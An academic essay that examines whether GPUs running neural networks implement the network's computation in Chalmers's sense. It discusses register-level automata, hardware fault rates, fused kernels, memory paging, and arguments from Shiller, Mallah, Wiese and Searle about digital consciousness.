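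A CSA also leaves out how long each step takes. A GPU at half its normal clock rate goes through the same states and implements the same CSA. Miłkowski (2011) objects that Chalmers's reliance on CSAs makes his account too narrow, because features such as timing are crucial in research on cognition. A psychologist does need timing to explain reaction times. For judging whether a chip follows its rules, timing matters only if the clock ticks too early, which would make the adder store −13.

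### Instructions, groups of threads and matrix units

Programs control these circuits through instructions. The basic one for neural networks multiplies two numbers and adds a third. If R1 and R2 contain the weights 2 and −1, and R3 and R4 contain the inputs 2 and 1, a thread can compute h1 in three instructions:

1. R5 = R1 · R3 + 0  
2. R5 = R2 · R4 + R5  
3. R5 = max(0, R5)

GPU threads run in groups, which the chipmaker NVIDIA calls warps. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-center GPU gate by gate, and a group in that GPU has 32 threads, a common size. The threads normally carry out the same instruction together, each on its own registers. The example network fits one group exactly, since 16 input pairs and two middle units make 32 results. Sixteen threads would have 2 and −1 in R1 and R2, and the other sixteen would have −1 and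 3. The three instructions would then compute h1 and h2 for every input pair in the table.

GPUs can do most of a large network's multiplication in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Such a unit takes a block of numbers A, a block B and a block of running totals C, and computes AB + C. For the example's first layer, A has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), B has 16 columns, one for each input pair, and C is all zeros. The unit needs 64 multiplications for the 32 sums, and the comparison with zero follows separately. In the chip that Tung and colleagues modelled, the unit keeps its totals in 32 bits even when it multiplies 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The order in which it adds the products can affect the last digits, but the rule still makes the new totals depend on the contents of A, B and C.

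### The register-level CSA

We can now state the chip's own CSA. Its components are:

- every register of every thread, and any separate stores for the matrix units' totals;
- an instruction counter for each thread or group, which contains the address of the next instruction;
- the storage cells of on-chip and main memory, including those that contain the program and the weights;
- the small stores that keep track of unfinished instructions and of which group runs next.

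Data from the rest of the computer arrives as input. The rule for R5 depends on the instruction at the counter's address. If that is instruction 2 above, then R5′ = R2 · R4 + R5, and if the instruction writes to a different register, R5′ = R5. The counter goes up by one unless the instruction is a jump.

| | Counter | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Before instruction 2 | 2 | 4 |
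| Before instruction 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Afterwards | 4 | 3 |

The 7 in R5 at the start is left over from earlier work. If someone used a debugging tool to put it back just before instruction 2, the thread would compute −1 · 1 + 7 and finish with 6. Although 6 is the wrong value for h1, it is the result the CSA's rules require, because they apply however R5 came to contain 7. Because the program is part of the state, the rules also cover programs that nobody has loaded. If instruction 2 had a minus in place of the plus, it would produce −5 in the normal run, and instruction 3 would turn that into 0.

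Different registers consist of different storage cells, so they meet the distinct-region condition. In memory, one address can correspond to more than one physical place, because the chip often keeps a copy of a word from main memory in a faster store nearby. A component therefore has to be a physical place rather than an address.

A real instruction also takes several ticks. The chip passes the test tick by tick if we count the parts that store half-finished results as components, or instruction by instruction if we check each register when its instruction has finished. The order in which groups of threads run can depend on how quickly main memory responds, which may vary between runs. We can treat these response times as inputs, as we did with the random number that picks a token.

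### How often do the rules fail?

Memory is the part best protected against errors. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word and uses them to detect and repair errors. A common scheme adds 8 bits to every 64 and can repair any single flipped bit, so 73 physical patterns count as the same word: the correct one and the 72 that differ from it by one bit. This groups bit patterns in the same way that the voltage ranges group voltages, and the rest of the chip again responds identically to every member of a group.

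The circuits that do the arithmetic usually have less protection. Engineers classify hardware faults by their effect on the program's output. Some faults do no harm, the hardware corrects or at least detects others, and the rest are silent, meaning that the program continues with a wrong result and no warning. The strong conditionals, however, apply to every component, so a fault that leaves a wrong number in a register violates them even if no later step uses that number. A detected error that stops the program also violates them. Measured rates of silent errors therefore understate how often the conditionals fail.

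Some of the latest measurements come from ByteDance. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored training jobs on around 10,000 GPUs for a total of 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 220 years on a single GPU.

Their main method uses a property of matrix multiplication. If C = AB, the row sums of C must equal A times the row sums of B. Take the example's first-layer weights as A, and the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) as the columns of B. C then has the rows (3, 5) and (1, 0), which sum to 8 and 1. The rows of B sum to 5 and 2, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 8 and 1. A wrong entry in C would normally make the two results differ. Rounding can also cause small differences, so the software repeats suspicious computations while the GPU is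 idle and compares the results bit by bit. Other checks compare the results of computations that training performs twice anyway. The checks may have missed some errors, although other tests found only one more.

Meta's figures are similar. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours in training runs on 16,000 GPUs, and that roughly 1.4% of these failures were silent errors. That is about one silent error per 3 million GPU-hours. Failures of all kinds occurred about once every five years per GPU.

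These rates are tiny compared with the amount of arithmetic. If a GPU sustains 10^14 operations a second, a cautious assumption for a large training job, it performs about 7 × 10^23 operations between incidents at ByteDance's rate. A 500-token reply from Qwen3-8B takes roughly 7.5 × 10^12 operations, so there would be one incident in about 90 billion replies. But this average combines many sound chips with a few bad ones. Meta (2025) says that random bit flips had once fallen to one fault per million devices, whereas *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the share of Meta's machines with silent corruption at about 1 in 1,000.

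Zheng and colleagues examined 23 of the faulty GPUs. Error-correcting memory was not the source of the corruption. Tests before the GPUs went into service caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year, which suggests wear. When the engineers replayed the computation that had raised the alarm, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts. Errors could also depend on the inputs. One GPU made mistakes in 32-bit matrix multiplication only when the inputs lay in certain ranges, much as the adder with the missing carry fails only on some inputs.

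### What "most situations" allows

Chalmers requires that the right next state follow "in all (or perhaps most) situations" in which the system is in the given state. Taken strictly, "all" would rule out every physical computer, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any of them. He allows exceptions for extraordinary environmental circumstances, which covers cosmic rays and chips that someone overheats or clocks too fast. It doesn't cover a worn-out circuit, because that fault is in the system itself.

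Requiring a transition to be right only in "most" situations allows for rare, intermittent faults, such as a GPU getting a multiplication wrong once in 100 million attempts. But the condition applies to each transition separately. The adder with the missing carry is right for most pairs of numbers but always wrong for 4 + (−1), so it breaks the rule for that pair in every situation. By this reading, a GPU that always fails in one range of values doesn't implement the CSA in its manual, even if it runs for weeks without processing a value in that range. It may well implement a different CSA, in which 4 + (−1) is −5.

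Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) point out in *The case for neurons* that manufacturers design and verify processors to follow a computational specification, usually the instruction set. Before production, engineers use simulations and formal proofs to check that the design will behave as specified despite physical effects such as electrons tunnelling through a transistor's insulation. After production, they test the chips. A GPU's designers fix the voltage ranges and the registers in advance, which removes the worry about Chalmers's long odds, that someone might choose the labels afterwards. Verification is evidence that a chip passes the combinatorial-state test, but the test doesn't require it, so an unverified chip with the same circuits would also pass.

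Kleiner and Ludwig go further and argue that if consciousness affects how a system's states develop, then AI on such chips can't be conscious, because design and verification exclude or suppress any departure from the specification. They leave open whether consciousness has such an effect. Someone who thinks consciousness consists in the computation would not expect it to cause departures.

Their formal version assumes that a chip never departs from its specification. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) concede in an earlier preprint, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, that verification is imperfect, but they expect the remaining errors to be mostly random. ByteDance's defective GPUs are evidence against this, since their errors recur on the same devices and often depend on the unit and the data. These errors give little support to the idea that consciousness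 acts through departures from the specification, because worn circuits are enough to explain them. But they do mean that factory certification can't establish whether a particular GPU still passes a year later.

A working GPU implements its register-level CSA. Its registers and memory cells are separate physical parts, its gates would produce the right next values even for combinations that never arise, and the exceptions are rare enough to fit the qualifier "most situations". But this CSA has a component for register R5 and none for h1, and it is the same whether the memory contains a language model, a weather forecast or random bits.

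## Where on the chip is a neuron?

To find h1, we have to look at what a particular program does with the registers and memory. We can start with a processor much simpler than a GPU, with only three registers for arithmetic. Its program loads a weight into R1 and an input into R2, multiplies them, and adds the product to a running sum in R3. It writes h1 to memory address 20, h2 to address 21 and y to address 22. The table shows the registers after each step for the inputs (2, 1).

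| Step | Operation | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load 2 and x1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | R3 = R1 · R2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Load −1 and x2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | R3 = R3 + R1 · R2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | R3 = max(0, R3), write to 20 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Load −1 and x1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | R3 = R1 · R2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 8 | Load 3 and x2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 9 | R3 = R3 + R1 · R2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | R3 = max(0, R3), write to 21 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
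| 11 | Load h1 and h2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | R3 = R1 − R2, write to 22 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

At step 2, R3 contains 4, the 2·x1 part of h1. By step 5 it contains h1. At step 7 it contains −2, the first part of h2, and at the end it contains y. R1 contains 3 from step 8 onward, first as a weight and then, from step 11, as h1, but nothing in R1 distinguishes the two.

The registers therefore fail the distinct-region condition, because R3 would have to be the region for h1, h2 and y. Using the instruction counter to determine which of them R3 stands for doesn't help. At the layer grain, the CSA must have both h1 = 3 and h2 = 1 when the first layer is complete, but R3 then contains only the 1.

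### Memory cells as regions

The memory cells at addresses 20, 21 and 22 do better. All 137 conditionals hold if we check the processor only at the end of each layer and read the phase p from the instruction counter. Address 20 keeps h1 during the second layer, and address 22 keeps the old y during the first. If we write 6 to address 20 and 9 to address 21 just before step 11, the program produces −3, as the rule for y requires.

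But this program wastes memory, because nothing uses h1 after the final subtraction. A more memory-efficient program would write y to address 20. At the end of the pass, h1's region would contain 2, although h1 stays at 3 under the CSA's rule.

Reusing memory is worthwhile in a large network. For each new token, Qwen3-8B produces 37 lists of 4,096 numbers. Two buffers, or reserved stretches of memory, are enough for these lists if the layers alternate between them. During a pass, one buffer holds 19 of the lists and the other holds 18, so a single slot holds the values of up to 19 units, one after another.

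We could change the CSA to fit this practice by giving it a component for each memory slot instead of each unit. In the version of the example that reuses memory, the component at address 20 would follow the rule for h1 in the first phase and take the value h1 − h2 in the second. The processor does implement that CSA. However, this doesn't establish whether there is an h1 on the chip, because the component corresponds to a slot rather than to h1.

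The memory locations a program uses can also change. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, points out that programs use virtual addresses, which the system translates into physical ones, so cells with adjacent virtual addresses may be far apart in the hardware. A program receives whatever memory is free when it starts, and a function it calls repeatedly may use different cells each time.

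### Tiles and fused kernels

On a GPU, the kernel for a large matrix multiplication works on many units at once. It divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads. The group loads a slice of the weights and the matching slice of the inputs into on-chip memory, multiplies them and adds the products to running totals in registers. Then it loads the next slice. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and each slice covers 64 of them, the totals are complete after 64 slices. The threads then write the totals to main memory and reuse the registers for other tiles.

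In the example network, a slice could be a single input. For (2, 1), the first slice gives totals of 4 and −2, and the second changes them to 3 and 1. The two sums build up at the same time in different registers, so tiling separates h1 and h2 more than the three-register program did. The registers still can't serve as permanent regions, because they hold partial sums at first and another unit's numbers later. The part of the GPU that handles a tile may also change from run to run. None of this affects where the finished result goes, so tiling is compatible with the distinct-region condition if we use main memory for the regions and check only when the kernel has finished.

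A fused kernel performs several operations in a row and keeps the intermediate results on the chip, because writing them to main memory and reading them back is slow. For the example network, it could compute h1 in one register and h2 in another, subtract them and write only y to memory. We can still find h1 and h2 if we check the registers just before the subtraction, when both contain the right values.

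FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, never produces some of the numbers in the textbook calculation. That calculation compares the query with the keys to get one score for each position so far. It then raises a fixed base to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. Unlike the weights set in training, these are calculated anew for every text. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight.

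Suppose three positions have scores of 1, 0 and 2, and their values are the single numbers 3, 1 and 7. Raising 2 to each score gives 2, 1 and 4 (the usual base is about 2.718). Dividing these by their sum gives attention weights of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, so the output is (2·3 + 1·1 + 4·7)/7 = 5.

FlashAttention processes the positions in blocks and keeps only the highest score so far, a running sum of the scores' exponentials, and a running sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. To avoid huge numbers, it subtracts the highest score so far from each score before taking the exponential, and it rescales both sums when it finds a higher score.

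| | Highest score | Total of powers | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| After scores 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rescaled for the score 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| After score 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 8.75 |

The output is 8.75/1.75 = 5, as before. But the attention weight 2/7 never appears, because the kernel discards the first score before it has the total to divide by.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 32 query heads. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head has 500,500 attention weights, because every position attends to itself and all earlier ones. The total is about 577 million, more than twice the number of components we counted in the earlier CSA. A GPU running FlashAttention doesn't implement a CSA with a component for each of these weights. It can still implement one that goes straight from the keys and values to the layer's output, so whether fusion prevents the GPU from implementing a CSA depends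 on how finely that CSA divides the computation.

### One sum on several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers spread each layer over several. On two GPUs, the example network could run as follows:

1. GPU A computes h1 = 3, and GPU B computes h2 = 1.
2. Each multiplies its result by the weight leading to y, which gives 3 on A and −1 on B.
3. The GPUs exchange these partial sums.
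4. Each GPU adds them and gets y = 2.

If a unit's 4,096 inputs were split evenly across eight GPUs, each GPU would add up 512 products before the exchange. As in a matrix unit, the grouping can change the last digits of the result.

The distinct-region condition is easy to meet for h1 and h2, which are on separate chips. For y, we have to wait until the hardware has done the addition. Before the exchange, we could take y's region to be one cell on each GPU and map the pair (3, −1) to 2, but then the addition would be part of our mapping. After step 4, there are two copies of y. The condition doesn't require a region to be in one piece, so the cells holding both copies can belong to y's region. If the cells contain the same number, that is y's value. If they differ, the region has no value, like a wire whose voltage is between the ranges for 0 and 1.

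Someone might object to a region spread over two chips. Shiller considers a contiguity constraint, which requires the material for each part to be connected. This would exclude the China Brain, Ned Block's thought experiment in which the citizens of China each play one neuron and communicate by radio. But Shiller suspects that the human brain might fail the constraint too, and it seems a poor reason to reject a sum that both GPUs have added correctly.

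### Paging and batching

The keys and values of a conversation take up more memory as the text grows, and the software can't predict its final length. PagedAttention, a method introduced with the open-source program vLLM, divides this memory into blocks that each hold a fixed number of positions, often 16. When a conversation fills its last block, the software gives it another, which can be anywhere in memory. A table for each conversation lists the physical locations of its blocks in the order of the text.

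Suppose each block has room for four positions, and a conversation of ten tokens has the table 7, 2, 5. To find the tenth token's key, the kernel calculates that the token is in the second position of the third block of text. The third entry in the table is 5, so the kernel reads the second position in physical block 5. If blocks 3, 8 and 1 had been free instead, the same key would be in block 1.

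Two conversations can also share a block. If both begin with the same standard instructions, the software can store the keys for those instructions once, and both tables will start with block 7. This doesn't affect a CSA for either conversation alone. But a CSA that covers both has separate components for the two sets of keys, which the distinct-region condition requires to be in separate regions. Implementing this CSA also requires the right behaviour in states where the two sets differ, and no contents of block 7 could produce such a state.

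When a GPU processes a batch of requests, it stores a separate value of each unit for each request. If one request has the inputs (2, 1) and another has (3, 1), a single pass computes h1 = 3 and h2 = 1 for the first and h1 = 5 and h2 = 0 for the second. The chip is running two copies of the network, which share weights but have separate activations, so each copy has its own h1. Chalmers allows one machine to implement several computations, and h1 and h2 occupy distinct regions within each copy.

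These regions move from one pass to the next. The software usually lets requests join and leave the batch between passes, so a conversation in the third row may move to the second when another one ends. The user's next message may go to a different machine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If he is right, we shouldn't expect the entity's parts to stay in one place on a chip.

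### Two remedies

Chalmers recognized a simpler form of this problem in his 1996 paper. He worried that his conditions might be too strong, since "not all existing computational systems have disjoint regions for each computational component". His example was virtual memory, where a component's value can be stored wherever there is free space and found through a pointer, which is a stored address. He suggested two ways to handle such cases.

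One option is a more flexible independence condition. Chalmers doesn't formulate one, but a natural candidate would require different components to have different regions at any one moment and let the regions change over time. This would cover reused buffers and requests that move within a batch. It would not quite cover PagedAttention, because the location of every key depends on the block table, so the keys' regions all overlap in the cells that hold the table.

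His other suggestion is two-stage implementation. The physical system implements a more complex CSA under the strict conditions, and this CSA is appropriately related to the simpler one we are interested in. Chalmers thinks we could analyse this relation by mathematics alone, "in terms of pointer values and the like". Questions about physical regions and causes then come up only in the first stage.

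For the example network, the complex CSA is the register-level one, which a working chip implements. Suppose the chip's memory includes four words, at addresses 20 to 23, and three pointers, P1, P2 and P3, which hold the addresses of h1, h2 and y. One of the four words is always free. The program writes each new result to the free word and changes that result's pointer to the new address, which frees the old word.

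The second stage needs a decoding rule that maps states of the complex CSA to states of the network's CSA. The value of h1 is the number in the word that P1 leads to, and h2 and y are decoded in the same way. The phase p is 1 when the instruction counter is at the start of the first layer and 2 when it is at the start of the second. States at other points in the program do not decode to any network state. As in the earlier example, the table begins when the input (2, 1) arrives, with the results for (3, 0) still in place.

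| | P1, P2, P3 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | p, h1, h2, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1) arrives | 20, 21, 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 | free | 1, 6, 0, 6 |
| After the first layer | 23, 20, 22 | 1 | free | 6 | 3 | 2, 3, 1, 6 |
| After the second layer | 23, 20, 21 | 1 | 2 | free | 3 | 1, 3, 1, 2 |

The last column agrees with what the network's own rules produce, even though word 20 starts as h1 and ends as h2.

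The relation has to hold for every state that decodes, because one correct run is only a trace. Running the complex CSA to its next decodable state and then decoding must give the same result as decoding first and then applying the network's rules. The network's CSA has 2 · 7 · 10 · 16 = 2,240 states, and each can receive any of 16 inputs. The pointers can be arranged in 24 ways, which gives 860,160 cases. The program always reads results through the pointers, so a proof for one arrangement works for all 24, and nobody has to check the cases one by one.

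This account also covers much of what GPUs do with large models. A conversation's row in a batch works like a pointer, and so does an entry in a block table. When two conversations share block 7, no contents of that block could make their keys differ. Two-stage implementation supplies the missing states, because the complex CSA includes states in which their block tables point to different blocks.

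In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah proposes a similar idea called the simulation principle. If a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements another, then the system implements both. Mallah treats the first computation's states as physical states and its rules as physical laws, so the second computation must meet the same kind of standard as the first. Chalmers requires only an "appropriate" relation at the second stage, and a careless choice of relation would make the first stage's restrictions ineffective.

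### The Number Mapper

Shiller describes a computer, the Number Mapper, that shows how this could happen. Someone assigns an arbitrary number to every possible state of a human brain, every perceptual input and every behavioural output. The computer has a table in its memory and three registers, which hold the numbers for the input, the brain state and the output. In each cycle, it looks up the current input and brain state in the table, then writes the numbers for the next brain state and the resulting behaviour into the second and third registers.

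We can describe this computer as having neurons if we say that a particular neuron is firing whenever the second register contains a number that stands for a brain state in which it fires. With these labels, the neurons all affect one another as they should, yet the computer only looks up numbers in a table. Shiller notes that nobody could build this computer even with all the matter in the visible universe.

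A Number Mapper for the example network is easy to build. We can give each of the 2,240 states the number

h1 + 7·h2 + 70·(y + 9) + 1120·(p − 1).

The state with p = 1, h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 2 gets the number 780. The table needs an entry for each combination of a state and one of the 16 inputs, or 35,840 entries of 12 bits, which fit into about 54 kilobytes. The device does no multiplication, and no part of it varies as h1 does. But we can decode h1 as the remainder when the state's number is divided by 7, which is 3 for 780. We can decode the other components by similar arithmetic, and every transition is correct under this decoding.

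If any decoding rule were allowed at the second stage, this device would implement the whole network, including h1 and h2. It is the dial from the discussion of Chalmers's definition, but with 2,240 positions. Requiring a short decoding rule would exclude Shiller's version, because only an enormous list could decode its arbitrary numbers, but it wouldn't exclude the small version, whose rule takes only a few lines.

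### Shiller's constraints

Shiller's solution is to restrict how we may divide a system into parts. In his work on consciousness, he thinks functionalists should require the parts to have "integrity", a kind of unity that doesn't depend on how we describe them. Several of his proposed constraints concern where the parts are.

Under separateness, the material that determines the state of one part must not overlap with the material that determines the state of another. This is close to the distinct-region condition. It excludes the Number Mapper, because the whole second register determines the state of every neuron. If we consider only the words themselves, a program with pointers satisfies separateness unless two components share a word.

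Independence requires that we can locate the material for one part without knowing how the other parts are configured. Shiller illustrates this with the Brain Pointer, a wall of frozen human brains, one for every possible brain state, and an arrow that a computer moves from each brain to its successor. The "pointed-at brain" changes just as a living one would, although every brain on the wall is inert. We can't locate any of its neurons without first checking where the arrow points.

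A block table breaks this rule too, since we have to read it to find a key. But the arrow's position fixes the state of every neuron, so the brains serve only as labels, while the table 7, 2, 5 gives only the locations of the keys. If someone changes a number in block 5, the next scores change even though the table stays the same. A rule against all pointers seems too strict, because it would treat these two cases alike.

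Shiller's continuity constraint requires a part to depend on the same material over time. Neurons largely satisfy it, since they last for years and replace their matter gradually, whereas a network's activations may be in different memory cells on every run. To support the constraint, he imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it and builds a new frozen brain from fresh atoms, in the state the first would have reached next. He doubts that this series of brains would be conscious. The example also suggests his complaint that stored data are passive, so it is hard to tell whether the intuition comes from the passivity or the break in continuity.

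Detachment concerns whether the material that makes up a part is determined while the part is in use. Shiller imagines a network running on many processors, several of which can handle any given layer. A root processor chooses one for each layer only when the previous layer is finished. While the third layer is running, nothing has yet determined which processor will run the fourth, so a structure that spans both layers has no definite location.

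Neither constraint helps limit the second stage. The Number Mapper keeps its state in the same register for as long as it exists, so it satisfies them better than a GPU does. They are additional requirements for people who think a mind needs a stable physical basis. Shiller says he is ambivalent about most of his proposals, and *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024) proposes only three new integrity constraints.

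Engineers could also satisfy continuity without changing the computation. Shiller suggests keeping a network's numbers at fixed physical addresses, or building chips that store each connection weight where the chip uses it. If implementing a network required continuity, changing the memory allocation settings could determine whether a GPU implements it, even though the program would perform the same operations on the same numbers. That would be a strange result for an account of computation. It is harder to say whether it would be equally strange for an account of consciousness.

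### How much a component gives away

Mallah also wants to exclude false implementations, but he would replace the distinct-region condition with a rule about information. He thinks that space, like energy, belongs to physics and should not appear in the definition of computation. He also thinks that requiring separate regions fails to exclude some ordinary false implementations. Suppose we have eight weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, and put some of them on a scale. The pointer's position shows which weights are present. If we label each position "prime" or "not prime" according to the binary number those weights represent, the scale appears to test numbers for primality. The weights and the pointer are in separate places, but whoever wrote the labels did the primality testing.

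Mallah proposes two rules for the physical state behind a component. First, the state must not let us work out the earlier components that determined the component's value, unless the value alone is enough to work them out. Second, the state must not reveal the present values of other components.

The first rule excludes the copying device, which passed Chalmers's test for the example network. In that device, the part labelled "h1 = 3" contains a record of the inputs. Two input pairs, (2, 1) and (3, 3), give h1 = 3, and the record shows which one occurred. In a real computation of h1, the memory word contains only the value 3. When h1 = 6, the word does reveal the inputs, but the rule allows this because only (3, 0) produces 6, so the value alone is enough to identify them.

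The second rule excludes the Number Mapper because the number 780, its physical state for h1 = 3, also fixes h2 = 1 and y = 2. A real h1 word doesn't fix h2 in this way. After an ordinary run, h1 = 6 does imply h2 = 0, but someone could write 9 into the word for h2 without changing h1.

The same rules support the conclusions about splitting and fusion. Before the two GPUs exchange their partial sums, the pair (3, −1) reveals h1 and h2, whereas y = 2 is compatible with five combinations of them. So y is not yet on the chips. With FlashAttention, someone could decode the missing attention weight 2/7 from the stored query and keys, but that supposed physical basis would reveal everything the weight was calculated from. Therefore the attention weights still don't count as implemented, even if two-stage implementation is allowed.

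The first rule, applied without exceptions, would also exclude some genuine cases. Suppose a kernel stores 2·x1 − x2, and the next kernel replaces negative numbers with zero when it reads them. Only the inputs (0, 3) give −3, so we can work out the inputs from that stored number, although six different inputs give h1 = 0. Mallah handles a similar case, a pointer whose exact position contains slight traces of other variables, by grouping the positions into ranges that don't overlap and treating each range as a single value. Similarly, if we count every sum of zero or less as one value, the stored number gives no more information about the inputs than h1 does. The rule still excludes the Number Mapper, because the numbers that stand for h1 = 3 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the numbers between them stand for other values of h1, so they don't form a range.

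We have to treat pointers more carefully, because if we count every word that P1 might lead to, h1 and h2 depend on the same four words. Mallah allows some sharing of this kind. In one of his examples, two numbers determine which of many stored values a program updates next, as when it draws an image on a screen. He lets these numbers supply an address for each value, as a row and a column would, provided that this doesn't let trivial systems pass. He doesn't discuss memory allocation, but his rules extend to it fairly naturally. We can hold the pointers fixed and check what we can read from the words, then check whether we can read any values from the pointers themselves.

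The example program passes, with h1 in whichever word P1 leads to. When P1 is 23 and P2 is 20, word 23 contains h1 and reveals nothing about word 20, and the addresses reveal nothing about either number. The Brain Pointer fails because the arrow reveals everything. Two conversations that share block 7 fail if treated as a single computation, because the cells that hold one conversation's keys also reveal the other's. But few people would want to treat two strangers' conversations as one computation, and the shared block makes no difference for either conversation alone.

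## Does it matter that a processor does the work?

For the inputs (2, 1), the three-register program leaves h1 = 3 and h2 = 1 in memory after the first layer. Neither value affects anything until step 11, when the processor copies both into registers to subtract one from the other. In a brain, one neuron acts on the next without a separate component fetching its state. Several writers think this difference prevents ordinary computers from having minds, even if every component of the right computation corresponds to some part of the chip.

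Shiller says computers lack causal integration, which a system has if the material behind each part is itself responsible for what that part brings about. Neurons qualify because they release neurotransmitters that directly change the state of their neighbours. The activations of a network on a computer stay in memory until a processor loads, alters and stores them, so they don't qualify. Shiller compares them to the frozen brains that a machine reads to build the next frozen brain. He allows that some neural circuits may depend heavily on control from elsewhere, but he doesn't think most do.

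A stored number does have some effects, however. If h2's register contained a 4 instead of a 1, different transistors would switch in the arithmetic unit. But the register doesn't control when this happens or which circuit it affects, because both depend on the current instruction. The complaint is therefore about what controls these effects.

### Causal flow

Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, uses the free energy principle to develop a more detailed version. The principle is Karl Friston's mathematical account of how organisms and similar systems keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. It divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it, and the "blanket" states in between, through which the system senses and acts. The internal states encode probabilities about the external ones. Wiese supposes that a computer simulates all of this and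 performs the same computations as a conscious organism, then asks whether anything might still be missing.

He finds four features that conscious organisms have and ordinary computers lack:

- their particular hardware strongly constrains what they compute;
- their computations cost little energy;
- the causal flow among the states in the computation matches the flow among the physical states;
- they stay in existence partly because of what they compute.

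Wiese doesn't think consciousness requires the first two. Animals with very different bodies are probably conscious, and it is hard to see why a wasteful system couldn't be. The fourth may be too strong, since it would rule out any conscious being in a simulated world. He thinks the third may be a real requirement.

In an organism, some internal states act directly on blanket states. Wiese contrasts this with a von Neumann computer, which keeps its program and data in a memory separate from its central processor. When such a computer simulates an organism, the internal and blanket states are both numbers in that memory, and one can affect the other only through the processor. He adds that states held in the small memories inside the processor also affect each other only through other parts of the processor.

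A GPU doesn't have one central processor of this kind. A large one has more than a hundred multiprocessors, each with its own registers and arithmetic units, so many activations can affect others at the same time. Some values also flow directly between circuits inside a matrix unit. For the inputs (2, 1), the products 4 and −1 can go from the multipliers to an adder without passing through memory. But even in a fused kernel, which keeps h1 and h2 in registers, a separate arithmetic unit does the subtraction. Wiese's description is wrong about the number of processors but right that one activation affects another only through separate circuits. He notes that chips that compute inside their memory may allow more direct interaction.

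Wiese explains why causal flow should matter by considering whether we could detach the agent from its world. We could in principle take a brain, whether biological or made of silicon neurons, out of a vat and connect it to a body without changing its internal structure. If one computer simulates both an agent and its surroundings, we can copy the agent's software into a robot, but we can't cut out the agent's hardware and install it there.

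This argument works best when the same computer also produces the agent's sensory signals. If a GPU ran only a network and received its inputs from a real camera, engineers could easily detach it and move it to another robot, even though its activations would still affect one another only through processors. So the argument gives some reason to distrust a simulated agent in a simulated world, but much less reason to think that a processor between h2 and y makes a difference. Wiese concedes he has no conclusive argument against someone who thinks moving the software is enough.

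### Setting h2 to 4

We can check more easily whether y depends on h2. We stop the program just before step 11, with the inputs still (2, 1), and write 4 to address 21 in place of the 1. The program then computes 3 − 4 and produces −1 instead of 2. If we painted a 4 over the 1 on a strip of film whose frames show 3, 1 and 2, the next frame would still show 2. Researchers often change a language model's activations while it runs to find out what they do.

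We have to make the change at the right time. If we write the 4 after step 11, the register already contains the old 1, and y is still 2. This doesn't violate the CSA's rule, because the decoding assigns states to the network only when a layer is complete.

The intervention shows that y depends on h2 as the network's rule requires, but it doesn't show how h2 affects y. A dedicated circuit could have wires permanently connecting the stores for h1 and h2 to a subtractor. A clerk could instead read h1 and h2 from two cards and write their difference on a third. If we changed h2 to 4, both would give −1.

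Chalmers's definition requires the earlier state to cause the later one, but the causation can be indirect. If it had to be direct, the dedicated circuit would fail too, because the subtractor's gates lie between the stores. Even in a one-bit adder, the input a affects the carry k only through intermediate wires. Anyone who thinks a GPU breaks the causal link has to explain which intermediaries break it and why an ordinary gate doesn't.

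### The demon and the slips of paper

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known case with a single intermediary. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, but the man understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers replies with a series of cases. First, a tiny demon replaces each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and does the same job. Then demons take over their neighbours' work until a single demon runs around the skull, tracking every neuron's state with marks on slips of paper, which is close to Searle's room. Chalmers thinks the causal pattern of the original brain is still there, among the slips. Changing the marks on one slip would lead to changes on others, just as a change in one neuron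 would affect others. The demon only helps these changes along, so it doesn't matter that it understands no Chinese. Chalmers says the same about a computer that simulates a brain, where the pattern is among the voltages that represent the neurons.

The slips are even more passive than memory cells, since ink doesn't drive any wires. If Chalmers is right about the slips, then passive memory cells don't prevent a GPU from implementing the network's computation. But many people find it incredible that a mind could consist of marks on paper, and they may take his reply as a reason to doubt that causal patterns are enough for a mind.

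In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) ask whether Searle's argument covers all programs. They compare a processor running an old-fashioned symbolic program to a secretary working with punched cards, but suggest that a stream of neurotransmitters is a better comparison for one running a neural network. This comparison only partly fits a GPU, because one arithmetic unit serves thousands of connections in turn, while the neurotransmitter released at one synapse acts mainly across that synapse.

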